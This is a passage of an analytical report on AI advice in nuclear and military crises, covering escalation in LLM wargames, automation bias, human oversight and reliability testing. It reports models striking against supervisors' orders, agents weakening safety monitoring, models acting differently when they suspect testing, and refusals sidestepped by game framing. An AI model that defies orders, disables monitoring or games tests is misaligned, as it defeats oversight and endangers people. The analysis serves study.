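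A model can also be consistent without being safe. Gemini was by far the most consistent on escalation, but it recommended both nuclear use and no escalation more often than any other model.

### Can better instructions reduce escalation?

Elbaum and Panter think researchers have overstated the danger because users can easily change a model's behaviour. They replayed a version of Rivera's game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, which they expected to be hard to restrain. They scored each country's actions, from −2 for steps towards peace to 60 for nuclear escalation.

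Without any changes, the average score was 6.37. Asking the model to write down ways of reducing tension before it acted cut the score by 57%, to 2.76, and the nuclear actions disappeared. A more neutral request, to weigh its objectives against the risk of provoking its rivals, cut the score by 28%, and a 50-word summary of research on escalation cut it by only 8%. Lowering the model's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, cut the score by up to 48%.

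Changing a few words or one setting had large effects, but Elbaum and Panter tested only one model, with ten runs for each change. They also did not measure whether the countries achieved their goals. An instruction to look for ways to calm a crisis should reduce false alarms, but it may also increase misses, because the model could recommend patience towards an opponent who is about to attack.

Instructions can also have unexpected results. Lamparth's team compared games with and without the president's three priorities, which were, in order, to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation. GPT-3.5 recommended firing on Chinese vessels more often when the priorities were included. It may have given more weight to the first priority than to the third.

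Other changes to a prompt can make some models less restrained. Jensen's team added one sentence saying that the country's survival was at stake and another mentioning a possible strategic nuclear strike. Together, these sentences increased the share of nuclear answers by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about four for GPT-5.2 and GLM. They made no significant difference to the other five models. Reports in a real crisis are likely to contain similar sentences.

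### Reasoning in Japanese

The language of a prompt can matter more than its content. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had nine models advise a nuclear-armed country competing for a resource with a country that had no nuclear weapons. The first nine rounds were the same every time, and the model chose only the last move. A nuclear strike would win at once, with no possibility of retaliation. Touchent told the model that its leaders expected to win and did not mention civilians.

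Touchent ran each version 30 times. These are the launch rates for Claude Sonnet 4.6:

| Position before the last move | Prompt in English | Prompt in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Losing badly | 97% | 90% |
| Level | 93% | 17% |
| Winning easily | 40% | 0% |

The other two Claude models were also more restrained in Japanese, as was Gemini Pro 3.1 when it was winning. The other five models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs whatever the language. From a level position, however, Claude Opus 4.6 launched in 30% of runs in Portuguese but never in English.

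To find the cause, Touchent gave Claude Sonnet an English prompt and told it which language to reason in. It launched from the winning position in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese. Its Japanese reasoning included the moral consequences and the millions of deaths, neither of which was in the prompt. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing links nuclear weapons more closely to their victims, but nobody outside the companies can check this against the models' training text.

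The instruction to reason in English had a surprisingly large effect by itself. The same model launched from the winning position in 40% of runs without it and 93% with it. A staff officer could easily add such an instruction so that colleagues could read the reasoning, without suspecting that it would affect the recommendation.

### Is it the model, its training or the game?

Researchers disagree about where the escalation comes from. Payne traces much of it to the models' own preferences, which training shapes. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame the text that the models are trained on. Books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, with much less on how to accept a defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it. They discuss their doubts in private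 meetings, and records of those meetings are not in the training data.

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), two analysts from the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory, suspect that escalation comes from how the game is set up. They simulated a border crisis between two nuclear powers. When the models set their own goals, they avoided war, even after one side received new battlefield nuclear weapons. But when League and Dawson then told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the models used nuclear weapons.

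They ran each version only a few times, which they acknowledge is too few to settle the question. Their game also differed from Payne's in letting the models describe any move instead of picking from a list. They propose running a single crisis a few hundred times with a single model, varying the goals and the list of moves separately. This experiment would need few resources and should be done before the press reports more claims about what AI "wants" in a nuclear crisis.

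The existing studies already show that the game matters a great deal, because GPT-5.2 took part in three of them:

| Study | Situation | What GPT-5.2 did |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Long crisis, no deadline | Reached 450 or more in 17% of games |
| Payne | Long crisis with a deadline | Reached 450 or more in every game |
| Touchent | One move, told to win, no retaliation possible | Launched in 93% to 100% of runs |
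| Jensen and colleagues | One recommendation from five options | Recommended nuclear use in under 2% of answers |

GPT-5.2's willingness to use nuclear weapons varies too much between games to be summarised in a single figure. Models also differ within the same game. From the level position in Touchent's game, with the prompt in English, Claude Opus 4.6 never launched and GPT-5.2 always did. Both the game and the model therefore matter. The training text plausibly matters too, but the evidence is weaker because nobody has yet trained two otherwise identical models on different accounts of nuclear strategy and compared them.

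If assigned goals cause much of the escalation, military users still face that risk, because a headquarters will nearly always give its software a goal. The goal "settle the dispute on our terms" is close to what a government in a border crisis would ask for.

### Invented stakes and missing people

The models may behave differently when they treat a crisis as a game. Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game because several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. The high launch rates were therefore measured using a framing chosen to avoid refusals. A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

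Fixed lists of options leave out much of what a real adviser would suggest, such as a private message to the enemy or a request for more information. Jensen's team repeated a small sample of questions with "none of the above" added. The models chose it in 19% of their answers on escalation, often to propose diplomacy backed by pressure. Across all topics, only one of the 40 alternatives had a nuclear element. Most of the alternatives were close to something on the original list, so the fixed lists probably distort the results without reversing them.

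The lack of human comparisons is more serious. Nobody has reported how experts would play Payne's games or answer Jensen's questions, and Lamparth's experts had no nuclear options. A model that threatens nuclear force in 20% of its answers could therefore be more or less aggressive than the officials it would advise. Even a good human comparison would have limits, because wargame players tend to act more readily than real leaders. Lamparth's team cites earlier American wargames in which the computer models that replaced people made the play more "rational" and used nuclear weapons more.

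Most of these results come from models that were no longer the newest at the end of 2026, but more capable models have not reliably shown more restraint. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes experiments by Xu and colleagues in which better reasoning did not prevent catastrophic choices. Some models launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders.

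In an informal test of newer models, one model's decision to strike depended on the enemy's nationality. Fitoussi (2026), in *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, asked models whether to destroy a missile battery that was about to kill 1,000 of their own civilians, when the strike would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Claude Sonnet 5.5 struck in 27 of 32 runs if the enemy civilians were Chinese or Iranian, in 13 if they were French, and in none if they were American. GPT, Grok, Mistral and Kimi struck most of the time whatever the nationality.

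Fitoussi's result comes from one blogger's experiment with one scenario, but Jensen's team also found differences between countries. Their models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of that gap may reflect the countries' real policies, which the models sometimes mentioned. Policy cannot explain Fitoussi's result, because only the victims' nationality changed between versions of the scenario.

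Claude Opus 5.5, from the same company, did not show this pattern, and Claude Haiku 5.5 showed a weaker version of it. A test of one model is therefore poor evidence about another, even one from the same company. An armed force that wanted to use a model's advice would have to test that exact version, with the instructions and in the languages its staff would use, and retest it after every update.

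## Does a person in the loop catch the machine's mistakes?

A person who has to approve a machine's advice will catch some of its mistakes and reject some of its good advice. Experiments disagree about which happens more often. Governments rely on this person anyway, partly because approval seems likely to stop errors, such as a language model's recommendation that changes with the language of the prompt, and to make somebody responsible for the result. But if an officer approves a target without time to check it, they take the blame for a mistake they could not have prevented.

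### Trusting too much and too little

Automation bias is acting on a machine's wrong advice or failing to act because the machine gave no alert. Algorithm aversion can mean either rejecting a machine's advice when it is right or rejecting it more often than the same advice from a person.

Researchers often measure automation bias and algorithm aversion by asking participants a question, recording their first answer, giving them advice that is randomly right or wrong, and then letting them change their answer. Switching to a wrong answer counts as automation bias, and refusing to switch to a right one counts as algorithm aversion.

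*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. Advice came from either an AI or a human analyst, and participants learned whether the adviser had been extensively tested or was still in testing. People who knew almost nothing about AI were slightly averse to it. Those who knew a little trusted it too much, and this overtrust levelled off among people who knew more.

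In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets did the same task in May 2025. Across all trials, the cadets followed wrong advice from the AI 3.9% of the time and the comparison group 9.0%. In the roughly half of trials where the advice was wrong, the cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the comparison group 18%, after adjusting for differences such as sex and knowledge of AI.

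Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* credits the cadets' training. That may be right, but nobody assigned some cadets to the training and others to go without it. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% of the practice questions right. The public got 52%, little better than guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The difference in how the two groups responded to advice remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, which makes skill a less likely explanation. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is probably not typical of the American military.

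The cadets were no better than the public at accepting good advice. By the researchers' count, cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%. These figures probably exaggerate how much people distrust AI. The paper describes counting trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But the published count for cadets, 516, is close to the number of all easy trials with AI advice, which is about 519 (236 cadets did five easy rounds each, and about 44% of rounds came with AI advice). If the count includes trials in which the AI agreed with a correct first answer, a cadet who sensibly kept that answer would count as averse to AI.

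The cadets also switched about as often for the AI as for the human analyst, so they showed no algorithm aversion in the second sense of the term. They were reluctant to change their minds, whoever was advising them. They switched nearly twice as often when the adviser had been extensively tested, but testing made little difference to the public.

### Soldiers who doubted the machine

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, came closer to real military work. Its researchers rebuilt the interface of an AI system used to choose targets and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. In *AI for Military Support*, the security expert Schneier (2026) quotes the main finding of "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. When the system explained its recommendations, participants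 were less averse to them and considered them more carefully.

Some of this caution may have been sensible, because a strike that could kill many civilians calls for better evidence. It becomes a bias if people reject the AI's recommendation but would accept an equally reliable one from a human.

An explanation can persuade people to accept advice without improving the advice. Explanations, like missile warnings, help most when they give the officer a fact to check instead of a percentage.

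### A false warning after four good ones

In an experiment for an undergraduate thesis, 113 people faced a situation like Petrov's, in which an alarm conflicted with the other evidence. In each of five simulated crises between the United States and North Korea, they had one minute and 45 seconds to decide whether to launch a pre-emptive nuclear strike. They could read 25 warning indicators, and some also saw an assessment that they believed came from an AI. After each of the first four crises, they learned whether North Korea had attacked.

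In the fifth crisis, the indicators suggested little danger, but the AI put the chance of a North Korean launch at 67% and recommended striking first. Among participants whose AI had been reliable in the first four crises, 31.4% struck first, compared with 8.8% of those without an AI and 9.1% of those whose AI had made one obvious mistake earlier.

The percentages fit groups of about 35, 34 and 44 people, which would mean 11, 3 and 4 launches, so the result depends on very few people. Most participants had no relevant expertise, and no group received the same advice from a human. But the pattern agrees with older research. In a review that Kahn and colleagues cite, Lyell and Coiera (2016) found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

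Using a second AI as the supervisor might not solve the problem. In the thesis, two older language models faced the same crises, ten times for each version. Without AI advice, neither launched in the fifth crisis. With advice from a previously reliable AI, GPT-4 launched in 40% of runs and GPT-3.5 in 90%.

### Why the experiments disagree

The timing of the AI's advice probably explains much of the difference. The cadets answered before they saw the AI's answer, and people tend to stick with an answer they have given. Participants in the nuclear experiment saw the AI's assessment alongside the evidence, before they had decided. Most military systems also show the machine's assessment before the operator decides. A Patriot operator, for example, sees a symbol that already labels the track as a missile. The West Point figures may therefore understate automation bias in real operations.

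The consequences of rejecting a machine's advice also depend on the task. An Israeli officer who rejects a recommended strike may let an enemy escape but avoids killing civilians. Someone who ignores a warning of nuclear attack may expect to lose a city. People can more easily distrust a machine that proposes doing harm than one that warns of it, which is a problem for early warning.

The cadets also knew their AI only from a description of its testing, whereas the nuclear group had learned to trust their adviser after it made four correct forecasts. Time seems to matter less than one might expect, since the nuclear group had at least ten times as long as the cadets for each decision and many of them still followed the false warning.

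None of these experiments covers cases where people never look at what the machine has recorded. According to Fogarty's inquiry into the Vincennes shootdown, Aegis left the crew to identify the aircraft, and the officer advising the captain did not check the altitude on his console. The inquiry therefore does not support Kahn and colleagues, who describe the shootdown as algorithm aversion and write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner but the crew rejected this.

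### When two judges are worse than one

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than people or AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were mainly in decision-making tasks, and the pairs did relatively better at creating things such as text.

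The result also depended on whether the person or the AI was better at the task alone. In one experiment on identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. People who were good at the task could tell when to listen to the AI. In another experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together only 69%, because people overruled the AI when it was right.

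Most crisis automation resembles the hotel-review experiment, because armed forces usually automate a step when the machine is faster or more accurate than the crew. However, these experiments generally count all errors equally, but in air defence a mistaken shot may do far more harm than a missed threat.

Suppose a machine proposes 1,000 shots, and the person who must approve them blocks 80% of the mistaken ones but also 10% of the correct ones. The last column gives the point at which this person does more good than harm.

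| Machine's accuracy | Mistaken shots blocked | Correct shots blocked | The person helps if a mistaken shot is worse than a missed threat by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40 of 50 | 95 of 950 | 2.4 |
| 99% | 8 of 10 | 99 of 990 | 12 |
| 99.9% | 0.8 of 1 | 99.9 of 999 | 125 |

A supervisor who was clearly useful with the first machine could cause more deaths than they prevent with the third. In practice, the supervisor's value would probably fall even faster as machines became more accurate, because people check a very accurate machine less carefully and would catch fewer than 80% of its mistakes. A supervisor may still be worth keeping. An officer who blocked only 1% of correct shots would be worth having with the 99.9% machine if a mistaken shot were more than about 12 times as bad as a missed threat. Shooting down an airliner, for example, is far more than 12 times as bad as letting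 through a drone that might damage an empty hangar.

### Who answers for the mistake?

Some philosophers worry about a responsibility gap, in which a machine does something terrible and nobody can fairly be blamed. Sparrow (2007) argued in *Killer Robots* that the programmers of an autonomous weapon could not have predicted its choice, the commander did not make that choice, and punishing a machine makes no sense. Putting a person in the loop appears to close the gap, because that person approved the attack.

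Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the person in the loop may be there mainly to absorb the blame. A car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest human operator can take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the system's reputation and its designers. The Gettysburg's captain took most of the blame for a shootdown in which faulty IFF equipment played a large part, although investigators thought he had enough other information to hold fire.

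The usual reply is that armed forces need someone to be accountable, and that the charge applies only when the supervisor has no real power to refuse. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a commander who had that power. In August 2009, Ramos was leading a platoon of Army Rangers in Afghanistan, 20 hours into a battle. Radio intercepts indicated that enemy fighters were closing in, snipers reported movement, and the machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised the team to fire, but they fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos immediately told a superior that the decision and the responsibility were his.

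Taking responsibility did not prevent the mistake. The three reports agreed, but they may not have been independent, because soldiers who have heard that the enemy is near are more likely to see movement as hostile. Ramos thinks software that compared sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have helped, but would not let it make the decision, because judging intent in close combat takes context that computers lack. Ramos is more willing to accept autonomous weapons at high altitude, where there is less clutter, but the Tornado and the Iranian airliner showed that aircraft can be hard to identify too.

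Blame can make people more careful only if they could have acted differently, so it should depend on how much control each person had. If an operator has eight seconds to approve a shot, most of the responsibility belongs to the officer who chose the operating mode, the commanders who decided how long crews would train, and the officials who knew that the identification friend or foe (IFF) system was unreliable.

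A dispute about targeting errors in Israel's war in Gaza shows how the explanation for an error affects which human decision to investigate. Early reports said that officers had only seconds to approve targets suggested by Lavender, a system that searched databases for suspected combatants. If so, an investigation would examine how officers checked the targets. Kahn and colleagues think these reports were probably wrong, and that the errors reflected how much confidence commanders required before a strike. In that case, the investigation would examine the decision that set the required level of confidence, which applied to every target on the list.

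If responsibility is shared more widely, each person who made a small decision can blame the others. Armed forces can reduce this risk by recording beforehand who set each threshold, who approved the mode and who accepted each known fault.

### What American policy requires

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 defines autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons and requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each attack. Those who authorise or operate the weapons must follow the laws of war and the rules of engagement. The department must test the weapons realistically, and trained operators must be able to understand the controls and switch functions on and off. AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, an entry in a policy database, also lists a requirement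 that people be able to intervene if a weapon starts to behave in unintended ways.

The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons requires senior officials to review and approve most new systems before development and again before use. It exempts some human-supervised defences from this review, including those that protect bases and crewed ships from sudden or overwhelming attacks. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for an urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the latest revision for keeping waivers and leaving important terms ambiguous.

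"Appropriate" is the most important of these terms. For a weapon that attacks vehicles in a defined area, a commander might exercise appropriate judgement by choosing the area and the hour, and nobody would need to see the individual target before the weapon struck. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes such systems in development, which let operators define the set of targets and a "kill box".

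Officials do not always describe the policy accurately. In June 2026 a Pentagon official was quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* as saying that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". But CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written about the 2012 version, noted that the phrase never appeared in department policy. The current directive could hardly require a human in the loop, since it sets out how to approve weapons that select and engage targets without further human intervention. A former official whose office rewrote the directive also recalls in War on the Rocks that many people inside the Pentagon thought it banned autonomous weapons.

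The official also said that responsibility for lawful use rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". That rule is sensible about software, but it leaves out the companies and procurement officials who decide what the operator can see.

The latest version the department is known to have published is from January 2023. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, set a deadline of 3 September for an update and ordered yearly reviews after that. In late July, Just Security described the update as pending, and it is unclear whether the department has issued it since.

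The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* says the memorandum places accountability for AI within the military chain of command instead of with an outside regulator. But the accountability clause only makes commanders and agency heads accountable for protecting free speech, privacy and civil liberties, and does not settle who is accountable when an AI helps to choose the wrong target.

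CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the update should cover software that selects targets and directs weapons, as well as the weapons themselves. But its own definition would apply only if the software can do this without further human intervention. A decision-support system would therefore be excluded as long as a person approved each suggestion, however quickly, even though automation bias causes harm when people approve suggestions in a hurry. A better rule would also cover software whose suggestions people nearly always approve.

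### When a veto is real

An operator can use a veto only if there is time to check the advice, and for planned strikes that depends largely on the number of staff. The United States struck 2,000 targets in Iran in 96 hours. If one officer had spent 20 minutes checking each target, seven officers would have had to be on duty at all times, which takes 21 people working eight-hour shifts. The XVIII Airborne Corps's targeting team of 20 would have been too small even if it had done nothing else. An army that uses AI to reduce its staff may be removing the people who would have checked the AI's work. More officers would not help with a Phalanx gun, for which the only usable veto is the choice of mode.

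The operator also needs information that did not come through the machine. In 1979 officers used direct lines to the satellites and radars to establish that the attack on their screens was false. In the harder West Point rounds, participants could not see one of the aircraft's three identifying features and had no way to verify the AI's answer. Other evidence is not enough by itself. The nuclear group could read 25 indicators, and many still followed the AI. Where time allows, operators could record their own judgement before they see the machine's, as the cadets did.

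Training should include the machine's failures, as Hawley recommends for Patriot crews. In the nuclear experiment, a single obvious mistake by the AI brought launches back to the level without AI. But the experiment tested only a false warning after that mistake, and people who have just seen an AI fail might also reject a true one. Crews therefore need to practise with both true and false warnings and learn afterwards which were which, so that they recognise the conditions in which the machine tends to be wrong.

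Finally, operators must be free to refuse. An officer who follows a mistaken recommendation can say that the system advised it, while one who rejects a correct recommendation is on record as overruling the machine before people died. A careful officer might approve doubtful targets for that reason alone. Commanders can change this by judging refusals on what the officer knew at the time and protecting officers who had good reason to refuse but turned out to be wrong.

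Approval records can show whether anyone is vetoing the system's recommendations. If tests show that a system is right 95% of the time in similar conditions, about 50 of every 1,000 recommendations should be wrong. A unit that approved all 1,000 almost certainly missed some of those errors.

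## How can a system be tested for events that almost never happen?

A few hundred test cases can show that a system is right about 95% of the time, but no practical number can show that a missile-warning system will go 1,000 years without falsely reporting an attack. Engineers have to add other evidence, such as mathematical proofs and long trials alongside human officers, each of which has limits.

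### Three thousand years without a mistake

Suppose a system has the same probability p of failing on every trial, and the result of one trial does not affect the next. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians look for the failure rate at which such a clean record would be only 5% likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is below 1%. If the rate were 1% or higher, the system would have had more than a 95% chance of failing at least once.

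The same formula applies when the test is measured in years. To show that a system makes fewer than one false attack assessment in 1,000 years, testers would have to run it for about 3,000 years without one. If it made one during the test, they would need about 4,700 years in total.

Real records are much shorter. The United States has watched for missiles since about 1960 and has never launched its own on a false alarm. After 66 years the upper bound is 3/66, or about 4.5% a year, so the record alone cannot rule out an average of one mistaken launch every 22 years. ShakeAlert had sent public earthquake alerts for about six years before its false warning in Nevada in 2025. That record could show only that completely false alerts were probably rarer than one every two years.

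*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) examines self-driving cars, which are easier to assess because every mile is a trial. Drivers in the United States have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles. A fleet of driverless cars would need to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show that it is at least as safe, and a large company can drive that far.

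Running 100 copies of missile warning software for 30 years would not amount to 3,000 years of testing, because all the copies would be monitoring the same events. Failures also come in clusters. In 1980, a faulty chip at NORAD sent out false data three times in ten days, after months with no sign of the fault. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) deals with such dependence between tests using Bayesian statistics, in which testers start from their confidence in the design and adjust it as results come in.

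Suppose engineers think there is a 10% chance of a hidden software flaw that would cause a false attack report every 50 years on average. If the flaw exists, the chance that a 30-year trial would produce no false reports is about 55%. After such a trial, the engineers should lower their estimate of the chance of a flaw from 10% to about 6%. Most of their confidence in the software still comes from what they knew about its design before the trial.

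Updates make the problem worse, because a new version has not been through the old version's trials. If a developer replaces its model every six months, no version ever has more than six months of operational data.

### What a simulator leaves out

Simulation lets testers run a system through thousands of years' worth of warnings without waiting for them to happen. American officers evaluated about 98 possible threats a year in 1979 and 1980, so 3,000 years of warnings would be about 294,000 assessments. A computer can easily generate that many cases, but they will contain only what the simulator's designers thought to include. A million simulated one-hour battles would not have revealed the clock error that let a Scud through at Dhahran, because in one hour Patriot's tracking window shifted by only 7 metres.

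The effect of such gaps can be written as a formula. Suppose a share u of real situations have some important feature that the simulator lacks. If the system fails in a share a of the familiar situations and a share f of the unfamiliar ones, its overall failure rate is

(1 − u)a + uf

More simulation improves the estimate of a, but not of u or f. If 1% of real situations are unfamiliar and the system fails in a tenth of those, the second term is one in 1,000, and even a billion simulations without a failure would not reduce it.

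Simulated cases may also be less varied than they look. Suppose a team writes 30 crises, a computer makes 100 versions of each, and the system passes all 3,000 cases. If the cases are independent, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.1%. But if the system tends to pass or fail all the versions of a crisis together, there are only about 30 independent trials, and the upper bound is about 10%.

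Simulators are still an inexpensive way to find faults that engineers can then fix. However, a system may pass a simulated test only because the simulator was too easy.

### Replays, proofs and silent trials

Recordings of past false alarms are more realistic than simulations. Testers could give a new system the data from NORAD's false alarms, the five missiles falsely reported to Petrov, and the Norwegian rocket. If it reported an attack in any of these cases, it would be unfit for use. Passing them all would prove much less, because there are so few. Five passes would show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 45%, since a system with that rate has about a 5% chance (0.55⁵) of passing all five. Developers also know these cases, and language models have been trained on accounts of them, so a correct answer may reflect prior knowledge of the case. Routine alerts that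 never became public would make a better test.

Another approach is to test the parts of the job that come up often. Countries launch hundreds of rockets a year, including satellite launches and missile tests. If the software recognises 3,000 launches without a mistake, its error rate at recognising them is probably below one in 1,000. But a system can fail even when its parts work. On the Vincennes, Aegis measured the airliner's altitude correctly and the crew still fired. Testers also have the fewest chances to check how well the system judges whether a launch is an attack.

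For small, critical components, engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a program meets a requirement for every possible input, including inputs nobody thought to test. For example, they might try to prove that a launcher never fires without a separate command to fire, whatever mode the battery is in. The Patriot software behind the loss of Lieutenant White's jet would have failed this check.

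A proof can show that a system follows its rule, but not that the rule is right. Patriot applied its rule correctly when it classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, but the rule's description of such missiles was too broad. Hostile intent has no mathematical definition that a proof could use.

The most realistic test is a silent trial, in which the software assesses live data while officers do their normal work without seeing the results. Investigators later compare the software's recorded assessments with what the officers did. The trial exposes the software to real noise, broken sensors and odd flight plans without putting anyone in danger, because nobody acts on its assessments.

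Silent trials are slow. At 98 assessments a year, a ten-year trial would provide 980. If the software made no errors in that time, this would put its error rate below about 0.3% per assessment, which could still mean a false report of an attack about every three years. The ten years might not include a serious crisis and would almost certainly not include a nuclear attack, so the trial would reveal almost nothing about how often the software misses real attacks. The trial also cannot show how officers will behave once they rely on the software, since nobody relies on it during the trial.

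### When an enemy chooses the conditions

All these methods depend on test conditions resembling the conditions in use, and an enemy will try to make them differ. Suppose software misclassifies one radar track in a million. A run of 3,000 random tests has only a 0.3% chance of revealing the fault. But if an enemy finds out what those rare tracks have in common, it can send only tracks of that kind, and the failure rate rises from one in a million to almost 100%.

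Decoys are the oldest form of this deception. In space, no air slows a light balloon, so it follows the same path as a heavy warhead. Spoofing means sending a false signal, such as a friendly IFF reply from a hostile aircraft. An enemy might also corrupt the data a model learns from. This could be the hardest form to detect, because testers often take their test cases from the same data, and the corrupted model would then pass the corrupted test.

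Defenders can look for features that are difficult to fake. For instance, when decoy balloons and warheads fall back into the atmosphere, the air slows the balloons much more, but by then the defenders have only about a minute left. Comparing independent sensors also helps, because the enemy has to fool two kinds of equipment at once.

Armed forces can hire people to attack a system before an enemy does. These testers search for the worst cases, so their attempts are not a random sample and the 3/n formula does not apply. They can instead measure how much effort it takes to fool the system. If a skilled team with full access to the software fails in six months, that is useful evidence, but a hostile state may have more people and more time. If the team succeeds, the developers can fix the weakness it found, and then they need a new team to look for others.

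### Is AI still brittle?

Brittleness is one of the main objections to using AI in nuclear warning. In the January 2025 debate that Breaking Defense covered, Paul Scharre said that AI systems are "terrible at adapting to novelty" and become "effectively blind" outside their training data. His examples were self-driving cars that drove well in some settings and then hit concrete barriers or fire trucks without warning. He therefore thought a nuclear crisis was the kind of situation in which AI would fail catastrophically.

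Results from 2026 contradict the general claim about novelty. In March the ARC Prize Foundation, which designs tests of reasoning, described a collection of small puzzle games without instructions, so players have to work out by experiment what the controls do and what the goal is. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people could solve all the games, while the leading AI systems scored below 1%.

Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup, where a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, which also preserves their earlier reasoning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in the adapted setup Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. It turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules and used them to plan its moves. Faisal (2026)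 reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100% with the adapted setup.

Scharre's statement that AI cannot adapt to new situations is therefore no longer true of the best general models, though it may still be true of narrower software, such as an image classifier inside a drone.

The games leave out much of what makes a crisis difficult. ARC Prize points out that the games, unlike the real world, have fixed rules and definite goals. One game has guards and moving patrols, but they follow set rules and do not study the player or plant false evidence. Players also learn by trying things, but a government cannot make threats just to find out how a nuclear rival reacts.

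The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, calls Astra impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) but says nobody knows how robust its new ability is. He expects many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. A better test for crisis work would put AI and experienced officers through the same unfamiliar scenarios, with an opposing team trying to mislead both.

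Astra's scores also depended heavily on the setup. In the standard setup, they ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning the settings allowed. Armed forces therefore need to test a model with the exact settings and surrounding software they will use. If a contractor later changes how the system stores its notes, the earlier results may no longer be valid.

Militaries are starting to gain experience with AI against real opponents in conventional war. In June 2026, Scharre and Depp revisited their earlier work on AI and nuclear stability and noted that the Pentagon had used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning in Iran. That experience is relevant to how AI handles deception, but the war provided far more data than a nuclear crisis would, and each decision had far less at stake.

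Scharre also warns that years of good results in peacetime could make officers trust a system too much, a concern that does not depend on whether AI can solve new puzzles. But *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that automation bias may become less likely as people gain knowledge and experience of AI. That is plausible for tools that make visible mistakes every week. If a warning system fails only once in 20 years, however, most officers will never see it fail, so they would need to get that experience from exercises.

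### Good conduct in tests

Patriot's software applies the same rules in a test as in a war. An AI agent may behave differently if it notices signs that it is in a test, and recent models often suspect that they are. If they act more carefully as a result, their test results will overstate how well they behave in real use.

In an emergency, a model's suspicion that it is being tested could cause the opposite problem, leading it to treat a real warning as an exercise. A nuclear crisis is so unlike normal work that it may look more like a test than anything else the model has seen.

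OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model trained for long tasks failed during limited internal use in new ways that the company's tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and added monitoring of the model's whole course of action before restoring limited access. Limited use worked well as a test here, but it can reveal only failures that happen fairly often.

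In October 2026 OpenAI reported two cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. A test record with no failures is only as reliable as the monitoring used to produce it. If the monitoring catches a share d of failures, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 3/n to 3/(nd), so the bound doubles when the monitoring catches half of them. If an agent can switch the monitoring off, a clean record is almost no evidence of safety. The monitoring of a silent trial should therefore run on separate equipment that the agent cannot change.

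Language models can also answer the same question differently on different runs, so testers have to repeat each case many times.

### Fail-safe reviews

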